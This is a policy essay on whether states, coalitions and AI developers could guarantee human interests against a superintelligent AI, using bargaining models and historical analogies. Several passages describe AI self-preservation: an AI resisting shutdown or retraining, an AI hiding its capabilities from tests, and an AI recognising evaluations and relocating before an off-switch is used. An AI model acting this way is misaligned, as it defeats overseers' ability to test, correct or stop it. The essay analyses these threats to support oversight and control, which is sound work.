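The claim that a guarantee needs a threatened loss is nearly right. The cases of South Tyrol and Latvia suggest that a stronger party sometimes keeps terms because its own politicians have come to prefer them, but then the guarantor is no longer a major reason it keeps them.

The claim that the AI would outmatch everyone could mean that it would win any open conflict, or that it would win without losing anything that mattered to it. The sceptic's argument depends on the second meaning, because a guarantor can be effective without being able to win. Austria, for example, got Italy to change its position on South Tyrol without any hope of defeating it. How large a loss the AI would have to expect in order to be deterred depends on what it would gain by breaking the terms.

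### How much leverage would be enough

Mohseni models this as people and an AI dividing a fixed stock of resources, such as land, energy and materials, with the total set to 1. The AI uses its share to pursue its goal, whatever that is. It is fully productive only if people get enough to keep their labour, institutions and infrastructure going. If the two sides cannot agree, the AI takes everything but loses human help and may suffer damage in the conflict. The model assumes only that the AI behaves as if it had goals, and makes no claim about its inner life.

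Three quantities decide whether an AI that cares nothing about people would still leave them as well off as they were before AI:

- *x*<sub>h</sub> is the share of resources people need for that. It can be well below 1, because AI makes resources more productive in human hands. In the formula Mohseni uses for calculations, people need a third of the resources if AI makes each unit three times as productive for them.
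- *θ* is the AI's independence, the fraction of its full productivity that it keeps without people.
- *γ* is the loss that others can impose on the AI if bargaining fails, as a fraction of the most it could produce.

If the AI refuses a deal, it ends up with *θ* − *γ*. If it accepts one that leaves people a share *x*, it gets 1 − *x*. So it prefers the deal only if *x* is less than 1 − *θ* + *γ*, and the deal is good enough for people only if *x* is more than *x*<sub>h</sub>. Both can be true only if

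*x*<sub>h</sub> < 1 − *θ* + *γ*.

Suppose *x*<sub>h</sub> is 0.3 and *θ* is 0.9, so the AI is nearly independent. If *γ* is 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.2 and the condition fails. The AI gets 0.8 by refusing, and at most 0.7 by leaving people what they need. If *γ* is 0.25, the right-hand side is 0.35 and the condition holds, because refusing now gets the AI only 0.65. Nobody has to defeat the AI, but the threatened loss is still very large, at a quarter of everything the AI could produce.

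An outside guarantor affects *γ* if the AI expects it to act. The term 1 − *θ* represents people's own material standing, meaning their ability to withhold something the AI needs. A guarantor and material standing can substitute for each other, much as they did in the civil war settlements Walter studied. If *θ* were 0.6, people would meet the condition without any guarantor.

A guarantor could raise *γ* with fairly crude tools. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, point out that an off switch for a dangerous AI would be useful even if it worked only some of the time. A switch that worked one time in three, and cut the AI's output by three-quarters when it did, would add 0.25 to *γ*. They also suggest an automatic system that could cripple production of the most advanced AI chips in an emergency, since losing those chips would probably hurt an AI more than it would hurt people.

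Meeting the condition does not always protect people. Suppose human labour and infrastructure need a share of 0.4 to keep working, and the other numbers are as before, with *γ* at 0.25. Leaving people 0.4 gives the AI 0.6. Leaving them 0.3 gives it 0.63, because without their help it produces at only nine-tenths of full productivity. Refusing gives it 0.65, more than either deal, so it refuses. Even if a suitable deal exists, the AI may be able to bargain people down to something worse. Mohseni shows that bargaining guarantees people only what they would have if the talks failed, which may be less than they had before AI.

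The larger worry is that *γ*, as a fraction of what the AI could produce, shrinks as the AI grows unless the guarantor's power grows too. If the AI's potential output rises tenfold and the guarantor can still do only the same damage, a *γ* of 0.25 becomes 0.025. People may also need a smaller share if AI has made them richer. But Mohseni doubts that the share they need can fall indefinitely, because people need land, food and energy, and technology reduces the amounts only up to a point.

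If *θ* reaches 1 and *γ* falls to 0, the sceptic is right, because an AI that does not care about people then loses something on every unit of resources it leaves them and gains nothing in return. Mohseni assumes that growing capability raises *θ* and lowers *γ*, but does not derive this from the model. If new kinds of work for people keep appearing, *θ* may never reach 1.

### An AI that still gains from human work

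Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, accepts almost all of the sceptic's assumptions and still finds reasons for the AI to show restraint. In the harshest cases, the AI gives no weight to human welfare, nobody can punish it and people have nowhere to flee.

Such an AI could take everything people have produced, or it could take only a part each year, like a tax. Taking everything brings in more at first, but people then have little reason to go on producing. Let *S* be what the AI gets in the year it takes everything, *s* what it gets in each later year, and *T* the yearly tax. Let *δ*, which is less than 1, be the value it puts on a gain next year compared with the same gain now. The AI prefers to tax if

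*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

If *S* is 100, *s* is 5 and *T* is 30, it will tax as long as *δ* is at least about 0.74. Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient enough, because people can back it up and it has no natural lifespan. If so, making an AI short-sighted so that it will not seek power could backfire, because this would also remove its reason to keep people productive.

Thompson also considers an AI that has only one chance to take from people, perhaps because other AIs have claims on the same goods. People can respond by producing only what they need to live on, which leaves little to steal. An AI that wants more has to pay for it in advance, and it will do so if it is patient enough to wait for delivery. For example, if trading is worth 10 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 6, it will pay only if goods delivered later are worth at least 60 per cent of what they would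 be worth now. People then deliver, because otherwise the AI would take what little they have. Thompson takes the idea from Peter Leeson's work on traders and bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

These results show that a much stronger party does not always take everything. They offer humans much less protection than a guarantee would, since the AI sets the tax and can raise it whenever doing so benefits it. Thompson accepts that the same reasoning applies to slavery, in which the owner leaves the slaves enough to stay productive.

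Both results also hold only if the AI wants what people produce. Thompson expects this because of comparative advantage. Even if an AI could do every job better than people, it might gain by leaving the simpler ones to them and using its own capacity for something more valuable. But if it could run the mines and farms it seized with its own machines and get 40 a year from them, *s* would be higher than *T*, and it would do better by taking everything, however patient it was. Mohseni mentions that the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half once tractors and motor vehicles took over the work that had given owners a reason to feed them.

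Salib and Goldstein propose using the law to make trade between people and AI more reliable. They assume an AI whose goals conflict with people's. The AI expects people to shut it down or reprogram it, and people expect it to resist, so each side has a reason to strike first. Threatening punishment does little to deter an AI that already expects to be shut down or reprogrammed. A pact not to destroy each other would not solve the problem either, because a side that had been destroyed could not sue over the breach.

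They therefore propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and bring lawsuits. A court can enforce a contract to exchange computing time for a medical discovery, and thousands of such exchanges may be worth more to both sides than a war. An AI with property also has something to lose, so fines can deter it. Fines also help a guarantor, which is more likely to impose penalties much smaller than shutdown.

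Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that rights would give an AI no reason to cooperate if it would lose almost nothing by attacking and gain nothing from trade. They think an AI would have to be extremely powerful to be in this position, with weapons that defeated people before they could destroy the resources it wanted.

But trade could also stop benefiting the AI much sooner, depending on what it is short of. An AI short of computer chips can gain by hiring people, who do not need those chips to live, but an AI short of energy competes with people for it and might gain more by letting them starve.

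The four results assume different things about the AI's need for people.

| Result | What it assumes about human output | When it stops protecting people |
|---|---|---|
| Mohseni's leverage condition | The AI may or may not need it, and *θ* measures how far it can do without | When *θ* is high and *γ* is too small to make up for it |
| Thompson's taxing AI | It falls if the AI takes everything, and the AI cannot fully replace it | When the AI can produce as much with what it seized |
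| Thompson's AI that pays in advance | The AI wants goods that people have not yet made | When ignoring or replacing people is worth as much |
| Salib and Goldstein's trade | People can still do some work at a lower cost to the AI than its own | When people use up what the AI is shortest of, or it is short of nothing |

### Bargains that neither side can trust

Even if a good bargain exists, the two sides may not reach it. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein models bargaining between people and AI in the same kind of way as bargaining between a minority and its government. In this kind of model, some split should suit both sides better than a war.

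Goldstein limits the analysis to AI of roughly human power, and compares the case of far more powerful AI to people stepping on anthills. Superintelligent AI is different because it would expect to gain more by fighting. If it had a 99 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy only 1 per cent of resources, it would expect to get about 98 per cent of the total by fighting. Peace would still be possible, but people could get at most about 2 per cent.

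#### Information

Goldstein thinks people and AI are unusually likely to fail to reach a bargain because they disagree about who would win a war. AI capabilities are hard to measure, and there has been no earlier war between them to learn from. People and AIs may also draw different conclusions from the same evidence, and each side has a reason to bluff.

Mohseni argues that if people will halt any AI they know to be highly capable, a capable AI has a reason to hide its ability. Even an aligned AI has this reason if it wants to continue its work, so catching an AI hiding its ability does not show that it means harm. The result requires that the drawbacks of hiding are small enough and that highly capable AIs are not too common. Under those conditions, tests reveal least about the AIs that most need monitoring. In the historical cases, monitors who could not see a breach usually lacked access,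 but monitors of a superintelligent AI might have full access and still not learn what they need to know.

#### Commitment

The problem that Walter found in civil wars is worse with superintelligent AI. A rebel army loses its power when it disarms on an agreed date, but Goldstein warns that an AI's power may grow in sudden jumps that nobody has agreed to or foreseen. Some terms of an agreement would also change the balance of power. For example, an AI that accepts an off-switch gives up power it may need in the next round of bargaining.

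Mohseni models this in two periods. After the first, people can halt the development of more capable AI and keep what they have. Suppose halting leaves people and the AI with 5 each. Continuing would produce a total of 30, but by then the AI would be strong enough to leave people only 3. People therefore halt, even though both sides would prefer to continue if people got 10 and the AI got 20. If the AI could commit to that split in advance, people would have no reason to halt.

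A guarantor could supply the commitment, but the arrangement would have to bind a party that may later outthink its designers. The terms also reflect each side's bargaining power when they are set. Mohseni concludes that people should build such commitment devices while they can still halt the transition. The great powers had the same opportunity with Romania before 1880, when they could still withhold recognition, but they accepted too little in return for granting it.

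#### Reciprocity

Goldstein doubts that people and AIs could rely on the kind of reciprocity that restrained German princes after 1648. Limits on war tend to depend on symmetry, as when each side spares the other's cities, but AIs may have no cities or civilians to spare. Their data centres may also be inside human cities.

People could try to create a symmetry. Goldstein revives the physicist Leo Szilard's suggestion for nuclear war, which was to publish a list of retaliatory targets in advance. Each human city might be paired with a cluster of computers that people would destroy if an AI attacked the city. The list would work only if the AI valued those computers and could not move or replace them, so it would probably become less useful as the AI spread.

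### How an AI differs from earlier stronger parties

The most important difference in people's favour is that potential guarantors build the stronger party. Governments and companies can decide whether to train an AI at all, what to test before releasing it and what it may control afterwards, whereas the European powers had to deal with whatever sultan the Ottoman Empire produced. This gives governments and companies a good deal of leverage early on. But they also expect to profit from the AI, while no guarantor of Mount Lebanon expected to profit from the Ottoman government. Taking a system away from millions of users is also far more disruptive than delaying its release.

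Developers can also try to give an AI goals that include people's interests. Success would lower *G*, the gain from a breach, so a guarantor would have less to deter. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers how a country with powerful AI could reassure its rivals, proposes writing commitments to respect other countries' sovereignty into the specification for how a model should behave. It also warns that present training methods sometimes fail to produce the intended behaviour, and that nobody knows how to prove to another country what an AI will do.

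An AI with partly shared goals might still not be safe enough. In Mohseni's model, alignment is the weight from 0 to 1 that the AI puts on human welfare compared with its own goal. For an AI that no longer needs people and faces no outside penalty, the required weight is at least

*κx*<sub>h</sub> / (*κx*<sub>h</sub> + *b*),

where *κ* is the AI's output per unit of resources and *b* is human welfare before AI. With *x*<sub>h</sub> at 0.3 and *b* at 0.63, the value in Mohseni's formula, the minimum is about 0.32 when *κ* is 1, 0.83 when it is 10 and 0.98 when it is 100. The exact figures mean little because they depend on the units. They rise because a more capable AI gives up more of its own goal by leaving people the same share.

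That trend depends on the AI having a goal it can never satisfy. If the AI can get enough of what it wants, or if human productivity grows as fast as its own, the required weight stays below a fixed level. The weight also has to last through any competition between AI systems that favours those that keep more for themselves.

The ability to copy AIs could both help and hinder a guarantor. A monitor can put identical copies of an AI through thousands of situations, including some that would be too dangerous to try in reality. Nobody could test Hitler this way before signing the Munich Agreement. But a penalty imposed on one copy may not affect the others, and all the copies share any hidden flaw. Copies might also coordinate more easily than people do. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs any right to reproduce without oversight, because AIs could soon outnumber humans.

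Researchers can also record everything an AI writes and study some of the internal activity that produces it, whereas consuls in Beirut had no such access to an Ottoman governor's thinking. But researchers cannot yet reliably determine an AI's goals. An AI's first chance to seize power would also be unlike the situations in its tests, and Goldstein notes that AI systems may behave unpredictably in such cases.

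### Who would guard the enforcer

A guarantor strong enough to bind a superintelligent AI might also be strong enough to do whatever people feared from the AI. *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (Hurwicz 2007) traces this problem to the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought that guards were no solution because nobody could trust them either. Plato had been more hopeful and thought it absurd that guardians should need oversight. The history of guarantees mostly supports Juvenal. For example, France protected Mount Lebanon's council for half a century and then dissolved it.

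Mohseni uses this point against the hope that law could protect people after they have lost their leverage. Somebody would have to enforce the law. If another AI enforced it, people would depend on how much that AI cared about them. If a constraint inside the AI itself enforced it, that constraint would be a form of alignment. Either way, protecting people through law would still require an aligned AI.

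Even if people stayed in charge of the enforcing AI, most of humanity could need protection from those people. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that whoever controlled such an AI could gain unprecedented legal power. The AI might detect and punish even the smallest offence, which would leave no room for civil disobedience against an unjust law.

The economist Robin Hanson has suggested a way to avoid relying on any single enforcer. His *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) compares people in a world of far more capable machines to retirees choosing a country to live in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mainly want a country that respects their property. If AIs keep the peace among themselves with the same law that they apply to people, they have a reason to uphold it. Hanson's *Chalmers Reply #2* adds that AIs should hesitate to break long-established contracts with people, because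 the practice of keeping contracts might then break down, along with the AIs' own social order.

Human claims might be protected if AIs found it hard to separate them from everyone else's, but the historical cases give some reason to doubt that they would. Romania broke its promise to its Jews, and the great powers went on making treaties with Romania and with each other. They could apparently tell a promise to a powerless group from a promise to a government, and a superintelligent AI probably could too. Human property might be safer if people and AIs held shares in the same companies, since an AI could not then attack human ownership without weakening its own.

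The regress may not have to continue forever, because the enforcer does not have to be stronger than the AI. In the earlier example, an outside threat to a quarter of the AI's potential output was enough. Several enforcers can also watch one another, as the European powers did in Lebanon in 1861. This fails if they find something they all want more than to uphold the guarantee, as Kraków's protectors did.

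Giving the enforcer a narrow task may also help. A device that can only cut the power to a data centre needs no goals of its own and is much easier to inspect than a general-purpose AI. But it would also be easier for a superintelligent AI to predict, and the AI might arrange to run somewhere else before anyone used the device. An enforcer that could anticipate this would need to be much closer to the AI in ability, and so would be harder to check.

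## States and coalitions of states as guardians

States are the obvious first candidates to act as guardians, meaning guarantors of human interests against superintelligent AI, because they have armies, courts and inspectors, and the companies that build AI have to obey their laws. Before a superintelligent AI exists, a state can only control the people who might build one, but afterwards it would have to make the AI itself keep its commitments. Nearly all the evidence about states and AI concerns the first task.

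### Survival and rivalry

An AI that took power away from people would also take it from their governments, so states have a stake in protecting people that few historical guarantors had in protecting weaker parties. The United States, for example, could stop protecting the Syrian Kurds and lose very little.

A strong interest in survival doesn't necessarily make a state hold back from building AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government puts the chance of losing control of AI at 20 per cent if it and a rival both race to build it, 15 per cent if only the rival does, and 2 per cent if neither does. Holding back alone would reduce the danger by 5 percentage points but let the rival build it first, which many governments would not accept. If both held back, the danger would fall by 18 points. The same fear can therefore lead a state to race when it acts alone but to stop when it is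 in a coalition, provided each member believes the others are stopping too.

States are also tempted to win the race. *Demonstrating Restraint* considers the possibility that AI could give one state a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to get its way by every kind of power and to keep that position indefinitely. The paper gives reasons for doubt, including that the state would first have to make nuclear retaliation against it bearable. But a government that believed such an advantage was possible might prefer a superintelligent AI under its own command to none at all. Everyone else would then need protection from the guardian, as Greek Cypriots did from Turkey in 1974.

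A coalition has better incentives than a single state, because most of its members would lose if one of them came to dominate. It would also answer to more people. About 96 per cent of the world's population lives outside the United States, and an American government gains little at home by protecting them.

### Whether states will still need their people

A state's interest in its own citizens may also weaken if automation means it no longer needs them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and his co-authors, makes this argument. As Mohseni summarises it, states, economies and cultures have stayed roughly in line with human interests partly because they relied on human labour and thinking, and automation would end that reliance.

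A government needs workers to tax, soldiers and police who will follow orders, and officials who will carry out its policies. These people can make it harder to govern badly by striking, deserting or working slowly, which gives rulers a reason to educate them, keep them healthy and listen to them. If AI did the work, the policing and the administration, a government could have revenue and force without anyone's cooperation, and this could happen without any AI rebelling.

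History gives the argument some support. Britain extended the vote to nearly all men and many women in 1918, when it had millions of men in uniform and women in its munitions factories. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow collapsed after an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, an order that automated forces might obey.

Oil states are a closer comparison, since their revenue depends little on their citizens' work. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that dependence on oil exports was associated with less democratic government. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over much longer periods, found in 2011 that growing oil income did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one. Institutions built while rulers needed their people may therefore survive after that need ends, as self-government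 in Åland outlived the League of Nations. But oil is only a partial test, because Norway still needs its people to run hospitals and serve in its army, and a fully automated state would not.

If Kulveit and his co-authors are right, people would lose their value to the state at about the time they most needed its protection. Something similar happened to the Syrian Kurds once the United States had another partner who could guard the prisons.

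### What the United States did in June 2026

The best recent evidence of a state's power over AI developers is the dispute between the American government and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Department of Defense had been in a legal and political fight with the company since February. The process that led to the June measures began in April, when Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking.

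On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. Conner (*The Many Open Questions*, Lawfare, 2026) describes a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly imposed no licensing requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees (Froman, *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*). Anthropic could not tell its users' nationalities in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone.

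The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models* (Addington, 2026) reported that Fable 5 would return to the public on 1 July. OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and waited until July for approval of a broad launch. *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) and the Center for American Progress both call the result a licensing system in all but name.

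These events show that a state can quickly make a developer on its own territory withdraw a product, and that other developers take notice. The government can also use its leverage repeatedly, because a company has to consider the government's reaction each time it releases a model, whereas the great powers could use recognition against Romania only once.

Just Security argues that courts would stop a compulsory permit system with no plausible basis in statute. The export controls relied on existing powers but were hard to keep in place. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) attributes their reversal partly to similar capabilities remaining available elsewhere. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. A more favourable reading is that the government wanted safeguards and lifted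 the ban when it got them. The public cannot tell which reading is more accurate, because the government has not published its framework.

None of this tests a state's power over an AI. The models did not resist, and company staff who wanted to obey the law shut them down. The ban also concerned access by outsiders. IAPS, an AI policy institute, points out that companies use their most capable models internally first and sometimes never release them, so an AI could become dangerous before any rule about release applied to it. An order to a company also would not recall a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are already public. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can then work only at the right chokepoints, which for AI mainly means computing hardware.

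### Who holds the leverage from chips

A state might have power over a superintelligent AI if it controlled something the AI needed. Mohseni proves that the AI must also be unable to get it from anyone else.

Suppose a year's supply of chips is worth 100 to the AI and would otherwise be worth 10 to the seller. A sole seller can bargain for any price between 10 and 100, and could accept less money in exchange for a promise to leave people enough land and energy. If two states can each supply all the chips the AI wants, each will undercut the other until the price is close to 10, even though the AI needs the chips as much as before. A coalition that sold jointly could again bargain for a higher price.

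Coalitions of this kind already exist in a limited form, and they give a few governments leverage that none of them has alone. The most advanced chips depend on printing machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, and most of the factories that use these machines are in Taiwan. When the United States wanted to restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment, it had to persuade the Netherlands and Japan to tighten their export rules, which they did in 2023.

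The leverage also belongs only to the governments that control the chips. In an example Mohseni calculates, a small group controls what the AI depends on, and everyone else controls nothing it needs. Even if the AI doesn't care about people at all, the small group stays as well off as it was before AI until the AI is almost independent. Everyone else needs a well-aligned AI much earlier, or generous treatment from the small group. If four or five governments control the chips, most people in the world would have to rely on that generosity.

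An embargo on chips is slow as well. It stops an AI from expanding and from replacing worn-out hardware, but the chips it already has will run for years. Germany's generals discounted Britain's naval blockade in 1914 for a similar reason. To act quickly, a coalition would have to cut the power to data centres, which would require the cooperation of the states where they stand. Cutting the power would be realistic while people still operate the power stations. Neither measure would work against an AI that had its own chip factories and electricity.

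### What people could do for themselves

Citizens of a democracy can vote against a government that fails to control AI, and can sometimes sue it. This gives them far more standing than the League's petitioners had, but it helps little when the government acts in secret. The Center for American Progress worries that an administration could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model and deny it to the other. It wants Congress to require disclosure and court review of any restriction on a model.

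People abroad have no vote in Washington or Beijing. A coalition would give their governments a voice, though this helps only if those governments represent them. Both kinds of standing also depend on the state's willingness to respect votes and court rulings. Strikes and refusals to serve have helped to enforce those votes and rulings in the past, but automation would weaken these forms of pressure too.

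### Checking agreements and checking the AI

Before superintelligence exists, the members of a coalition mostly have to monitor one another. *Demonstrating Restraint* distinguishes two things a rival would want to know: that a country's known AI systems cannot or will not do what the country has promised to avoid, and that it has no powerful hidden systems.

Large data centres are relatively easy to find because they need many specialised chips and a lot of electricity, but proving that a country has no secret ones could still require inspectors to track much of its computing power. Checking what a known system can do is harder. The methods are at an early stage, and a developer may not want foreign inspectors to learn how it built the model. Anyone with access to the weights can also cheaply undo the training that makes a model refuse certain requests, so inspectors would have to confirm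 that nobody had altered the model since they tested it.

A state that monitors its own developers has legal powers that a foreign inspector lacks. But it faces the further problem that an AI system may recognise that it is being examined. This problem would become much worse with a superintelligent AI.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test in which, in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The model may not have acted on this thought. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports Anthropic's own figures, which come from readings of the model's internal activity. In 43 per cent of the transcripts from an automated audit, a judge model found that Mythos 5.2 treated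 the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, compared with 36 per cent for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

Suppose a guardian relies on a test that safe models always pass and that catches 80 per cent of unsafe ones. If a fifth of new models are unsafe, a model that passes has about a 5 per cent chance of being unsafe. If unsafe models recognise the test and behave well, so that it catches only 20 per cent of them, that chance rises to about 17 per cent, only slightly below the 20 per cent chance before the test.

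Testers can also watch a model while it works, typically by having another AI read its actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. States may therefore still be able to count chips long after they stop understanding what runs on them.

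### Four proposals

Researchers have suggested several ways for states to bind one another or their AI systems. The four below differ most in who would have to act after a breach.

| Proposal | Who would enforce it | What enforcement would cost |
|---|---|---|
| A treaty against superintelligence | A new agency would inspect, and member governments would act on what it found | Most advanced AI development, intrusive inspections and possibly a war |
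| Threatened sabotage | Rival states, each for its own reasons | Retaliation, with a risk of escalation |
| Restraint | The leading state itself, or a third country holding its assets | Valuable assets and some freedom to use force |
| Treaty-following AI | The AI systems themselves | Difficult research, and giving up systems that obey every order |

#### A treaty against superintelligence

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban the development of superintelligent AI, which the institute believes would probably kill everyone. States would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared sites under international monitoring. They would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and report those above 10<sup>22</sup> in advance.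 Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about twenty times the upper limit by common estimates, so the treaty would stop most of what the leading companies do.

The decision rules avoid some old mistakes. An executive council of fifteen states could order an inspection by majority vote. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats, but not the veto they hold on the Security Council. In an emergency, the agency's head could tighten the limits for thirty days without the council's agreement. States outside the treaty would lose the right to own large numbers of AI chips.

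This is the only one of the four proposals that would never require anyone to restrain a superintelligent AI, but it would be hard to enforce against a great power. ECOWAS did not carry out its threat against Niger, even though Niger had no nuclear weapons. If China or the United States refused to join, the other states would have to risk a nuclear war or let that country continue, and each might hope that another would take the risk.

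The treaty would also have to work almost perfectly, because the draft assumes that a single superintelligence could kill everyone. Its annotations cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired the bomb. Four exceptions is a respectable record for nuclear weapons, but under the draft's assumption each one would count as a failure of the treaty.

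#### Threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed a kind of deterrence that needs no treaty. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state seemed close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps starting with cyberattacks to spoil a training run and bombing the data centre if those failed. The threat of sabotage was meant to deter any state from trying.

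The proposal has an advantage over most historical guarantees because the enforcers would act to save themselves and would not have to care about a foreign minority. It could also deter a state that would never accept inspectors.

The threat of sabotage works only if rivals see the danger in time. A missile launch is visible within minutes, but progress towards superintelligence may consist of better software inside buildings that look the same. Rivals may act too late if they wait for certainty, but if they act on suspicion they will attack harmless projects. A state that expects sabotage whether or not it holds back has less reason to hold back. The threat also protects governments from domination by one another and ordinary people only incidentally, so it would not protect people from an AI that every government had decided to tolerate.

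#### Restraint

*Demonstrating Restraint* starts from the same fear of attack but examines how the leading state, the United States, could reassure its rivals. It would commit not to threaten their survival, even if AI made that easy. In the terms used for historical guarantees, the United States would be the stronger party promising to spare weaker ones.

A government's commitment not to dominate others has to leave it worse off if it later breaks that commitment. Making a large sacrifice to show goodwill would not be enough, because a government that secretly planned to dominate others would gain even more than a peaceful government from not being attacked early, and so would be willing to make the same sacrifice. The United States could, for instance, keep a large number of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked, the host country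 could seize or destroy the chips. More speculative options include weapons that can fire only in response to aggression.

The deposit would have to matter to a country far stronger than the one that made it, which is the same difficulty Walter found in civil wars. Chips that are valuable today might be trivial after AI had multiplied the American economy, and a deposit large enough to bind that future country may be politically impossible now. The paper suggests increasing the deposit over time, or depositing things AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. The host would also have to destroy the chips before the United States could take them back by force. A later president might also want different things from the one who signed.

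These objections are strongest if rivals are sure that the United States will gain overwhelming power. If they doubt it, or expect to catch up in a few years, modest reassurance might be enough to prevent a war. But restraint only limits how people use AI against each other, so it would not protect anyone from an AI that its own government could not control.

#### Treaty-following AI

States could also try to build their promises into their AI systems. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that AI agents working for governments should obey instructions unless doing so would break a designated treaty. An agent planning cyberattacks would refuse to target a power grid that the treaty protected. An agent might likewise keep making payments that a leading state had promised to poorer ones, even after that state no longer had a reason to.

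Treaty-following AI agents would make compliance easier to monitor. Governments resist inspections of what they order their AI to do, because the orders reveal secrets. Inspectors might instead confirm that the agents are designed to follow the treaty, without seeing their orders. Enforcing each term would then require no army or vote, and guarantors would not have time to lose interest before enforcement began.

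The paper presents all this as conditional on solving the technical problems. Nobody can yet make an AI refuse reliably, or prove to a suspicious rival that it will. The agents would also have to interpret vague treaty language honestly when their own government wanted another reading, and pass their commitment on to any AI they helped build. *Demonstrating Restraint* notes that a method for permanently fixing an AI's principles could preserve bad principles as well as good ones. For superintelligent AI, the approach is circular, because an AI that followed a treaty faithfully would already be largely aligned.

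Each of the four would be easier to operate if governments knew where the world's AI chips were. Treaty inspectors need this information, and saboteurs would need it to find their target. A host country would want to know what share of a rival's computing power had been deposited with it, and a treaty-following agent would offer little reassurance if an agent that didn't follow treaties could be running in an undeclared building. A register of large chip clusters would require much less trust than any of the full proposals, but governments would have to create a body to keep it, because no international agency yet does for AI what the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material.

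## AI developers as guardians

Each AI developer already knows how many chips its data centres hold and what those chips are running, which governments would need a register to learn. A developer also makes the AI that could become the stronger party, sells its services, tests it, and can retrain it or take it out of use. No historical guarantor was in this position. To be comparable, the highlanders' neighbour would have to have founded their government, earned its income by hiring out that government's soldiers, and written most of the reports on the soldiers' conduct.

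This gives a developer tools that states lack, but also reasons not to use them. A developer could also become the stronger party itself if a superintelligent AI obeyed its makers and nobody else could resist them.

### Before a model is released

The case for developers as guardians is strongest in the months before a release, when outsiders may not know that a model exists. Their staff have full access to it and can stop training the same day if they find something alarming. A state would first have to hear about the problem, find a law that covered it and send an order, which the same staff would then have to carry out.

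Enforcement is also easier before release, because no customer depends on the model yet. The developer controls all the hardware the model runs on and can correct a fault by retraining it.

OpenAI has reportedly used this power. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company paused training and evaluation of its top models in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) quotes their essay and says it names no outside verifier.

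The advantage shrinks after release, much as the great powers' leverage over Romania shrank after recognition. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, so withdrawing all its models would cost it about $1.3 billion a week. The company has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, which it would struggle to pay for during a long pause. If a developer's engineers rely on a model to write code and check other models, switching it off would also interrupt safety work.

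### What a developer stands to lose

An AI that escaped control would harm the people who built it along with everyone else, so developers share states' interest in survival. For lesser disasters, their interests differ from the public's, because a company cannot lose more than it owns.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company worth $500 billion could earn $10 billion by releasing a model that has a 1 per cent chance of doing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, five times the profit. But the company can't lose more than the $500 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $5 billion, and its shareholders expect to gain from the release.

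Anthropic has tried to correct for this through its governance. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, describes a public benefit corporation. The company's directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

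### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to keep the directors to that balance. Anthropic originally planned for the trust's five members, who would have no financial stake in the company, to choose a growing share of the board. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that their appointees had become a majority when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board.

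The filing divides control among five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | At most 49.9 per cent of the general vote |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1 per cent of the general vote, including elections for the seats the trust does not fill |
| T | The trust | Election and removal of a majority of the board |
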